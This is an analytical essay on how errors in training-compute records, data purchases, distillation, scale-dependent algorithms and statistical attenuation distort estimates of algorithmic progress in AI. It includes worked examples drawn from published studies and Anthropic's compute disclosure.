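Records often cover only part of a model's training compute. If they include pretraining but leave out reinforcement learning, the error depends on how pretraining's share of the total changes. If the share is constant, even at 50 percent, recorded compute is too low but its growth rate is correct. If the share falls from 95 to 50 percent in one year, recorded growth is too low by a factor of 1.9 and the residual is too high by the same factor. Spread over three years, the same shift inflates the residual by a factor of 1.24 a year. These figures assume that a FLOP of reinforcement learning raises capability as much as a FLOP of pretraining. If it raises capability less, the error is smaller.

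Counting reinforcement learning compute can also be a mistake. An analyst who measures progress by pretraining loss should subtract only pretraining compute, because using the total would make the residual too low whenever reinforcement learning's share was rising. Analysts should therefore check which stages of training a published total covers. Anthropic has stated that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes post-training. Kaplan's article gives the figure alongside the company's loss curve, but the two don't cover the same stages of training.

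Distillation raises a similar question, because a student model depends on the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT used 3 percent of its teacher's training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but the gain disappears when both models are counted, since together they used 103 percent of the teacher's compute. According to Epoch AI's essay, compute records usually count only the student. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped distilled models from this part of their analysis. In a sample that includes distilled models, the trend is wrong only if teachers' compute grows at a different rate from students' compute.

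Purchased data is a separate input with its own return. Let g_X be its yearly log growth, and w the capability gain from one log unit of data divided by the gain from one log unit of compute. If an analyst leaves data out:

residual = g_A − δ + w × g_X

If w is 0.3 and data purchases triple every year, true algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year appears as 4.2-fold. If purchases start growing 10-fold a year, the residual rises to 6-fold, and algorithmic progress seems to have sped up even though laboratories have only bought more data.

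No one outside the laboratories can make this correction with much confidence. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data, and w is uncertain too. But Epoch AI's essay puts data-related costs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, including the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Data can matter a great deal even at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attributed a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to data and a 3.7-fold gain to models.

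The standard residual already includes better data, so leaving purchased data out of the inputs is not always an error. But a forecaster who wants to know how fast AI would improve if spending stopped growing should treat purchased data as an input, like chips.

### When an algorithm's value depends on scale

The analysis so far assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the saving varies with scale, no single way of dividing progress between compute and algorithms is correct, even with perfect records.

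*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using newer algorithms. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so effective compute has grown 10-fold. Since the 2026 model used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the newer algorithms seem to have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3.

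The company could instead test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. At 10^25 FLOP, they match the old algorithms at 2.5 × 10^25, a saving of only 2.5-fold. Tripling the compute must then account for the remaining factor of 4. Algorithms get 52 percent of the log growth in the first calculation and 40 percent in the second. The 12-point difference comes from using new algorithms and more compute together, and the data give no basis for assigning it to either.

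Cunningham and colleagues give a more extreme case. Let T be training compute and A the quality of algorithms, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. The usual method is to divide capability by T and treat the result as algorithmic efficiency. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100 and measured efficiency is 10. If T rises to 100 and the algorithms stay the same, capability rises to 10,000 and measured efficiency to 100. Measured algorithmic progress is tenfold, although the developer has only bought more compute. If researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability doesn't change, so measured algorithmic progress is zero.

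Over long periods, the choice of compute scale can matter more than any plausible bookkeeping error. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a projection from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) in which efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the path that compute actually followed, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline an analyst chooses.

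Davidson expects a much smaller gap in practice. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and over such a short interval training compute grows too little to change an algorithm's value much. Frequent measurement limits how much compute growth an analyst can mistake for a new discovery, but it doesn't remove the dependence on scale, because each comparison takes place at a larger scale than the last.

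Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that growth in compute may have influenced which algorithms researchers looked for. Developers who expect to train much larger models have good reason to prefer methods that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods, and neither the 3.3-fold nor the 2.5-fold figure in Davidson's example measures how fast they would find those.

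## When the return to compute is estimated from the same noisy data

Random errors in compute records do little harm if an analyst already knows the return to compute, β. But many studies have to estimate β and algorithmic progress together from the same records. Random errors then make the estimate of β too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress too high, and a larger sample does not remove these biases.

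### How random error turns into algorithmic progress

In a joint fit, an analyst regresses capability on log compute and release date. The true relationship is:

capability = constant + (β × log compute) + (βg_A × date) + noise

The date variable picks up everything that grows steadily, including the trend in compute. The estimate of β therefore comes from how far each model's compute was above or below the norm when it appeared. V is the variance of these differences in true compute.

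Now add classical error to the records, meaning error unrelated to the true value and to everything else in the equation. The recorded spread rises to V plus the variance of the error, but the extra variation has no connection with capability. Models with unusually high recorded compute have, on average, used less than the records show, so they are less capable than their recorded compute would suggest. The coefficient on compute shrinks from β to λβ, where:

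λ = V ÷ (V + variance of the error)

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation" and call λ the "reliability ratio." Attenuation is a basic result in errors-in-variables, the study of regressions with mismeasured explanatory variables. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains that error in one variable also tends to distort the coefficients on the others, which here means the coefficient on the date.

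Capability rises by β(g_A + g_C) a year, however badly anyone records compute. The regression attributes λβg_C of that rise to compute, and the remainder becomes the coefficient on date:

β(g_A + g_C) − λβg_C = β(g_A + (1 − λ)g_C)

Dividing by the shrunken coefficient on compute gives:

estimated progress = (g_A + (1 − λ)g_C) ÷ λ

Two errors push the estimate up: the numerator includes part of the growth in compute, and the divisor is too small. If true algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year and compute grows 4-fold, the estimate is 4.0-fold with a λ of 0.9, 5.6-fold with 0.8 and 36-fold with 0.5.

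More data does not remove the bias caused by a noisy control variable. In a simulation in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), that bias stayed level as the sample grew from 400 to 25,600 observations. In AI accounting, compute is the control variable, since the analyst wants to know how capability changes with date while compute stays fixed. When compute records are noisy, the regression holds compute only partly fixed. Economists have the same problem when they test whether a suspected cause explains a result. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) warns that adding a noisy measure of that cause to the regression is often a weak test.

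Errors in the capability scores don't have this effect. They scatter the results, but they average out over a large sample if they are random.

### Why samples of leading models are fragile

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) points out that the size of the bias depends on how large the errors are compared with the true spread. A database that includes small academic models has a wide spread of compute within each year. A sample of only the leading developers' best models has much less spread, because those developers train at similar scales.

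The table assumes that compute records are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation in logs), with true progress of 3-fold and compute growth of 4-fold, as before.

| Typical spread in true compute within a year | Reliability ratio, λ | Estimated algorithmic progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factor of 10 | 0.97 | 3.2-fold |
| Factor of 3 | 0.88 | 4.2-fold |
| Factor of 2 | 0.75 | 7.0-fold |
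| Factor of 1.5 | 0.50 | 36-fold |

The records are equally accurate in every row. An analyst who restricts the sample to the best models, perhaps because only those matter for the question, can more than double the estimate without making any new mistake.

The danger is easy to miss because compute also grows over time. Suppose the sample covers five years and the spread in compute within a year is a factor of 2. Then 96 percent of the variation in recorded compute is real if growth from year to year is included, but only 75 percent is real after the regression removes the time trend.

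Controlling for the developer can increase the bias. Economists often compare each firm only with itself, to allow for lasting differences between firms. The resulting coefficients are often disappointingly small, and *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (Griliches and Hausman, 1986) describes the usual explanation, that measurement error makes up a larger share of the variation in such comparisons. Suppose the error variance in compute is a tenth of V, so that λ is 0.91 and estimated progress is 3.8-fold. If three-quarters of V consists of lasting differences between developers, removing them leaves a quarter of the true variation and all of the random error. λ then falls to 0.71, and the estimate rises to 8.1-fold. Comparing each model with the same developer's previous model has the same effect.

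Comparing models within a firm does help with persistent errors. If an analyst overstates one company's chip utilisation by the same proportion every time, the error cancels out when the analyst compares only that company's models.

### Running the regression backwards

An analyst can also predict recorded compute from capability and date. The coefficient on date shows how fast the compute needed for a given capability is changing, so reversing its sign gives algorithmic progress. In this regression, random errors in compute only add scatter, but noise in capability, which includes differences between developers' algorithms, causes attenuation.

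Let μ be the share of the variation in capability, after time trends are taken out, that comes from compute. The two regressions give:

capability on compute and date: (g_A + g_C) ÷ λ − g_C

compute on capability and date: μ(g_A + g_C) − g_C

The top line is the earlier formula rearranged. The ordinary regression divides the true growth of effective compute by λ, while the reverse regression multiplies it by μ. Neither λ nor μ can exceed 1, so the ordinary regression overstates progress and the reverse regression understates it. If λ and μ are both 0.8 in the running example, the estimates are 5.6-fold and 1.8-fold, compared with the true 3-fold.

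The analyst can calculate these bounds without knowing λ or μ. The product of λ and μ is the squared correlation between capability and recorded compute after removing time trends, which is 0.64 in this example. Because μ is at most 1, λ must be at least 0.64. When the correlation is weak, the bounds become too wide to be useful. If μ were 0.5, the reverse regression would give 0.87-fold, implying that algorithms were getting worse.

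The true rate lies between the bounds only if the errors in compute are classical, the noise in capability is unrelated to compute, and the relationship between the two is linear. Drift in the records moves both bounds together. If the records overstate compute growth by a factor of 2 a year, the bounds become 2.8-fold and 0.9-fold, and the true rate lies outside them.

### Errors from filling gaps in the records

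Analysts often have to estimate compute that developers haven't published, and the resulting errors may not be classical. For some models in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu calculated compute from training time, the number of chips, their peak speed and how fully the developers had used the chips. They often assumed 30 percent utilization when they had no better information.

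Suppose compute is recorded using a standard assumed utilisation of 30 percent, and actual utilisation varies around that value for reasons unrelated to the other figures. True compute then equals recorded compute plus a random error, which statisticians call Berkson error. With classical error, recorded compute instead equals true compute plus a random error. Berkson error does not shrink β, because a model with twice the recorded compute of another did, on average, use twice as much.

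This protection disappears if the assumed value is systematically wrong. If developers use large clusters less efficiently, a twofold difference in recorded compute corresponds to less than a twofold difference in true compute. The estimate of β is then too low, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. If utilisation changes over the years, the error in recorded compute changes with it.

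Inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores causes a more basic problem, because the analyst then uses capability to explain itself. A model with unusually good algorithms scores well, so the analyst overestimates its compute and attributes its algorithmic advantage to compute. In the extreme case, the analyst estimates every compute figure from a fixed relationship between scores and compute, and the regression reproduces that relationship perfectly and shows no algorithmic progress. If the relationship already allows for some yearly progress, the regression returns the assumed rate.

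### The 2024 estimate for language models

The best-known joint estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study that preceded the benchmark work of Ho's team. The researchers collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. Their equation, simplified, has one term for model size and one for data:

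loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^a + B ÷ (effective data)^b

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The effective amounts are the actual amounts multiplied by efficiencies that grow at a constant rate each year. The exponents a and b measure how quickly loss falls as developers add parameters and data, respectively, so b plays the same role for data as β does for compute.

The fit gave data an exponent of 0.040 and a yearly time coefficient of 0.036. Dividing the time coefficient by the exponent gives 0.9 log units a year, or 2.5-fold annual growth in data efficiency. Parameter efficiency hardly grew. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times data, the log growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the two log rates. The researchers found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is 2.7-fold progress a year. The 95 percent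 confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold progress a year.

The separate estimates for data and parameters were less certain than the total. Neither time coefficient was statistically significant, and in the resampled datasets, one tended to be low when the other was high.

The way Ho and colleagues handled missing data changed their central estimate of annual progress by a factor of about four. Their main analysis measured data by the size of the training set, but some developers train on the same text several times. When they counted repeated text and dropped about 90 models with an unknown number of repetitions, the halving time fell to 3.5 months, or 11-fold progress a year. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass through the data, it was 9.1 months, or 2.5-fold. They considered the results broadly consistent because the confidence intervals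 overlapped.

Using similar methods in computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu had found a similar rate, with a halving time of nine months and an interval of 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still includes the 2024 estimate among four measures of efficiency progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate at about 3-fold but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

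### When developers choose inputs to suit their algorithms

The 2024 estimate could still be biased even with perfect records, because the study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms. A developer that knows how good its algorithms are may choose its compute and data accordingly. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) worked out how this affects the estimate.

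To simplify, he considered data alone. Let b be the true data exponent, g_D the yearly log growth of data efficiency and g_X that of dataset size. Let ε be the amount by which a model's log data efficiency exceeds the average for its date. Then:

log loss = constant − b(log data + g_D × date + ε)

The analyst can't observe ε. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression credits data with some of the benefit of the algorithms, and the estimated exponent is too high. If they use less data, it is too low. With V now standing for the variance of log data around its time trend, the regression multiplies the exponent by:

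m = 1 + (covariance of log data with ε) ÷ V

and the estimated growth of data efficiency becomes:

(g_D + g_X) ÷ m − g_X

This is the formula for random error with m in place of λ. Attenuation is a special case, in which a model with overstated data appears to have bad algorithms. Random error can only make the exponent too low, but m can also exceed 1, making the exponent too high. By Whitfill's theorem, estimated progress is too low when the covariance is positive and too high when it is negative. The theorem requires that datasets are growing, more data helps, algorithms are improving, and the covariance is not so negative that m falls to zero or below.

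The correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size could plausibly be positive or negative. A developer with a strong engineering team may be good at both algorithms and gathering data. But a developer with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without a huge dataset, and so have less reason to collect one.

Whitfill tested the theorem with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true exponent at 0.37 and true progress at 45 percent a year, then simulated differences in algorithms between developers and varied their correlation with dataset size. The regression estimated progress at 16.5 percent a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He cautions that the size of the bias depends on how much he assumed algorithms differ between developers. By the formula above, with datasets growing about 2.6-fold a year, these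 results correspond to an exponent only about 25 percent too high in the first case and 25 percent too low in the second.

### Testing the factor of nine

Whitfill's evidence that the bias is large in practice is that two estimates of the data exponent differ widely. The 2024 study estimated 0.04, but experiments that vary the data while keeping the algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. The formula for progress divides by this exponent, so a first correction would make estimated data-efficiency growth about nine times slower. The newsletter essay's author, who also led the 2024 study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

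Random error in the data records alone could not plausibly produce this gap. That would require a λ of 0.04 ÷ 0.37, or 0.11, which means an error variance about eight times the true variance. If datasets from the same year typically differed by a factor of 10, the records would have to be wrong by a typical factor of about 700. Even if the datasets differed by only a factor of 2, the records would have to be wrong by a factor of 7.

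An m of 0.11 would also require developers to have made extreme choices. A developer with 10 times as much data as its contemporaries would typically have had algorithms almost 8 times less data-efficient.

The growth of datasets is a stronger test. Training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year on average, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, close to the rate that fits Whitfill's simulation. That is 0.92 log units a year, and the 2024 study found that data efficiency grew by 0.90. If m were 0.11, true growth in data efficiency would be 0.11 × (0.90 + 0.92) − 0.92, or −0.72. Algorithms would then have needed about twice as much data each year to reach the same loss, which contradicts the theorem's condition that algorithms improve.

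For progress to be zero or better, m must be at least 0.5. In this simplified model, random error and developers' choices together could have halved the exponent from about 0.08 to 0.04, but they could not have reduced it from 0.37 to 0.04, so most of that gap must have another cause.

One possible explanation is irreducible loss, the part of the error that no amount of data or compute can remove. The experiments behind the 0.37 figure treat it separately, but the main 2024 model leaves it out. If more data could remove only a ninth of a model's loss, an exponent of 0.37 on that ninth would look like 0.04 on the total loss. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible term hardly changed their exponents. But they estimated the irreducible loss on the main benchmark at roughly zero, so this was a weak check.

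They preferred an explanation based on scale. About 80 percent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. Experiments published in 2020 had also found that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.048, close to the 2024 result, so not all the experimental evidence favours a high exponent.

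The calculation behind the factor of nine is also incomplete. It replaces the exponent but keeps the old time coefficient, even though attributing more of the improvement to data would leave less to attribute to the date. Whitfill calls the factor a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. His argument still applies to almost any study that infers algorithmic progress from models developers chose to build, but the size and even the direction of the bias remain unknown.

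### Estimates from benchmark scores

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues checked their family-based estimate against other methods, using much the same records:

| Source of the return to compute | Return to compute | Yearly capability gain at fixed compute | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slopes within three model families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6-fold |
| One slope across all models, ignoring date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold |
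| Regression on compute and date together | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20-fold |

The compute slope estimated across all models is too high because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. Without a date variable, the slope includes the effects of both, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

The joint regression gives a return to compute of 0.12, roughly three-quarters of the average within families. Classical error in compute with a variance about a third of the true spread would explain the difference, and would turn true progress of about 6-fold into an estimate of 20-fold. Attenuation is therefore a possible cause, but the same pattern would appear if developers with better algorithms used less compute. The lower return could also be correct, since the slope within the LLaMA 3.1 family was the same.

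The methods' estimates of the yearly capability gain at fixed compute differ by less than a factor of two, but their estimates of algorithmic progress, measured in compute, range from 2.7-fold to 20-fold. Much of this disagreement arises when the researchers divide the capability gain by the return to compute and convert the result out of logs.

The researchers also tried the direct method, which tracks the least compute needed to reach a given capability and so doesn't require an estimate of the return to compute. The estimated rates of progress ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold. This method can mistake one developer's inefficiency for progress across the field. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

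*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, applied the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line through the models trained with the least compute at each capability level. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was about 60-fold. The author's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

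Like a reverse regression, this method predicts compute at a given capability, so random errors in compute do not attenuate the estimate. But it follows only the models with the lowest recorded compute, which tends to be understated. If 20 models reach a level with identical true compute, and the records are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the lowest recorded figure will be about half the true one. An early version of the MIRI analysis gave about 200-fold a year because a couple of models had faulty compute figures, which the author later corrected.

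The starting point of each line can also distort the estimate. A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were mainly responsible for the result. Their developers, the critic argued, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with less compute and no new discovery. The author repeated the analysis without the two models and found a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause.

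The objection does hold for individual levels. At one level, Grok 3 set the starting point, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. This produced the implausible 30,000-fold rate, and excluding Grok 3 still left a rate of more than 3,000-fold. Leading models without reliable compute estimates are missing from the data, and some of them may have reached a level earlier and with less compute than the model used as the starting point.

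Even an accurate catch-up rate would measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, which is not what the growth accounting estimates. Developers can catch up partly by distilling the models that reached the capability first. A developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no stronger model to distill, so algorithmic progress at the frontier could be considerably slower than 16-fold a year.

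## Errors in the compute figures and their direction

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, so most of the figures in these studies are outsiders' estimates. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that these estimates had typically been too high for its models. Whether that changes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on how the error has changed over the years. Other errors in the records go in both directions.

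### Estimating a training run from outside

One method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training text. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter: two to predict the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token, often a small part of the total. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

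The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pretraining, on chips that can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At peak speed, they would have performed 1.9 × 10^25 operations in that time. The pretraining run performed about 17 percent of that number. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilisation would have overestimated V3's compute by a factor of 2.3.

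For a closed model, outsiders have to guess nearly all of these numbers. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov says he had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, which comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure, he lowered his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which comes to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter as much.

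The hardware method gives much the same two estimates. Nesov's first guess corresponded to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic. Running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, they would have performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations. His revised guess was about 25,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, which they do half as fast. Under the same assumptions, they would have performed 7.7 × 10^25 operations. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders often infer a closed model's size from the compute they think its developer had.

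Other plausible assumptions widen the range further. With 25,000 to 50,000 chips, 60 to 120 days, 30 to 50 percent utilisation and either kind of arithmetic, the estimate ranges from 4 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 13-fold difference. For an open model like V3, the main uncertainty comes from a few kinds of operation that the formula leaves out. A database that lists one figure for each model presents both kinds of estimate as if they were equally reliable.

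### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar statement and added that some models used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

The word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks these include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, and probably Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave an upper limit instead of a figure for each model, and the statement covers a single year, so it corrects the level of many estimates but doesn't provide a growth rate.

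Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking efficient, but McCandlish supports lowering the compute threshold for regulation from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most developers.

Anthropic had corrected an outsider in the same direction before. Willison (2025) quotes a note that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, added to an article in March 2025. Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. As a rough check, $30 million rents an H100 for 15 million hours at $2 an hour, which gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the chip runs at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed.

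The table shows the corrected rate of algorithmic progress for different ways the overestimate could change over two years. In each case, recorded compute grows 5-fold a year and effective compute 12-fold, so the uncorrected residual is 2.4-fold a year.

| Overestimate at the start | Overestimate two years later | True yearly growth of compute | Corrected residual |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 5-fold | 2.4-fold |
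| 2-fold | 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| None | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 7.1-fold | 1.7-fold |

Some evidence suggests that part of the error is constant. Mollick's correction shows that at least one outsider's estimate was already too high in early 2025, but not by how much. Nesov cut his forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He had cut his Opus 4 estimate by the same factor of four, so he still expects the next model to use about 20 times as much compute as Opus 4. But his new numbers are also guesses, and he may have applied one correction to both models because he had nothing better to use. A series of true figures for the Claude models released since 2023 would settle the question, but Anthropic has not published one.

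The disclosure also weakens the case for the common practice of taking compute growth from the largest training runs and capability from the best models. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold, and names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. If some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than a fifth of that, the compute and capability series describe different models. In an extreme case, compute for the most capable models might only double over two years while compute for the largest runs grows 25-fold. The residual for the most capable models would then be 8.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

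### Chip utilisation

Missing a rise in utilisation inflates the residual. If larger clusters run less efficiently, missing the decline makes the residual too small. A fall in utilisation from 40 to 30 percent over two years, for example, would make recorded compute growth too high by a factor of 1.15 a year.

These errors are limited because chips can't exceed their peak speed. If utilisation doubled from 30 to 60 percent over three years and an analyst missed the change completely, the residual would be inflated by only 1.26-fold a year, and utilisation couldn't double again. Utilisation alone therefore can't explain a residual of 3-fold a year sustained for a decade.

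Engineering that only offsets a decline in utilisation is harder to classify. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that Anthropic trains at 60 percent utilisation and then buys more chips. Utilisation drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster has trouble moving data between chips, and engineers then bring it back to 60. An outsider who assumes a constant 60 percent measures the growth of compute correctly. But the engineers have made training on the larger cluster 1.5 times as fast, and they may well list that as an efficiency gain.

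An analyst who combines the company's list of gains with an outside estimate of compute growth counts the same work twice. If the number of chips tripled, effective compute grew 3-fold, but the combined figure is 4.5-fold. Byrnes suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted such work when he guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. Amodei said that his guess took hardware and efficiency into account. Byrnes inferred the rest, and he has never trained a language model and asks for other explanations.

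Calculating the residual by subtraction avoids this double counting, because the analyst never adds up individual improvements. But it counts the engineers' work as compute growth rather than algorithmic progress. Denison preferred the opposite treatment for better scheduling of factory machines.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips work faster when they store numbers at lower precision, meaning with fewer digits. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. An analyst using the hardware method has to know which precision the developer used, and a wrong guess changes the compute estimate by a factor of two. The parameters-and-tokens method doesn't have this problem, because the number of operations is the same at any precision.

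Wrong guesses about training precision cause larger errors on newer chips. On Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Nesov, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit. If an analyst wrongly assumes 8-bit training on both Rubin and the older chips, the compute overestimate rises from 2-fold to 4.4-fold when the developer changes chips, so recorded compute growth over that period is too high by a factor of 2.2. If the analyst instead misses a real move to 8-bit training, recorded growth is too low and algorithmic progress appears faster than it was.

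Even a correct count of operations treats them all as equal, whatever their precision. Developers often have to change their training methods before they can use low precision without losing quality. Byrnes gives the example of a new chip with faster low-precision arithmetic. Engineers adapt their software to use it, which cuts the price of training by a factor of 1.3. To an outsider this looks like better hardware, while the company may call it a better algorithm, so this gain too can be counted as both.

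### Reinforcement learning

When a developer adds reinforcement learning, multiplying parameters by pretraining tokens underestimates compute because it leaves this stage out. The hardware method usually includes the stage but overestimates its compute, because it assumes the chips run faster than they do. A model spends much of reinforcement learning generating answers, and during generation the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

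A developer might pretrain a model for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, then run reinforcement learning on the same chips for 60 days at 10 percent. The true total is equivalent to 42 days at full utilisation. Counting only pretraining gives 36 days, which is 14 percent too low, while applying 40 percent utilisation to both stages gives 60 days, which is 43 percent too high. If the developer did no reinforcement learning the year before, the first error makes the residual for the year with reinforcement learning 17 percent too high, and the second makes it 30 percent too low.

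The real errors could be larger or smaller, because developers rarely publish how much compute each stage uses. Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP covers both stages together, so it can't be used to separate them.

### Teachers, reused models and failed runs

Generating synthetic data takes little compute. A teacher model with a trillion active parameters uses about two operations per parameter to produce each token, so a trillion tokens take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is under 3 percent of Nesov's revised figure for Opus 4. Training the teacher takes far more compute than generating the data.

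Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. He considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model of Mythos 5's class. Adding all of this to a student model that used 7 × 10^25 FLOP would raise the student's compute about fivefold. But Anthropic also sells the larger model and could use it to teach several others, so attributing all of its compute to one student would overstate that student's total. Analysts have no agreed way to divide the compute among these uses.

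Some of the low figures Anthropic disclosed may reflect this kind of inheritance. If so, they are accurate but give a poor idea of what a developer starting from scratch would need.

Developers can also extend an old model instead of training a new one. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing this. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 for a second release, the second model took 7 × 10^25 in total. Recording only the addition makes compute seem to fall. But adding the two models' totals to get the company's overall use would count the first 5 × 10^25 twice.

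Failed runs don't count as training compute, so the first layer of the accounting should leave them out. The hardware method can include them by accident when an analyst knows only how long a developer had a cluster. If failures take up a growing share of that time, recorded compute grows too fast and the residual is too low. These runs belong in research compute in the second layer, since laboratories learn from them. Developers don't usually publish how much compute they spend on failed runs, so the size of the error is unknown.

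### Research compute

Analysts estimate a laboratory's research compute from its total computing capacity, which they infer from electricity or spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers. Its best evidence is for OpenAI, which reported using 0.2 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To convert power into compute, the researchers assume that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold, after a short delay. They divide the added power by what each type of chip draws, and express the result as the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed. They also made a second estimate, from OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives both results:

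| Basis of the estimate | H100 equivalents, end of 2024 | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electrical power | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 | 1,640,000 | 3.2-fold |

The two methods agree closely for 2025 and their ranges overlap for 2024, so the researchers reasonably call them consistent. They prefer the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions. But the growth rates, which the accounting uses, differ by a factor of 1.4.

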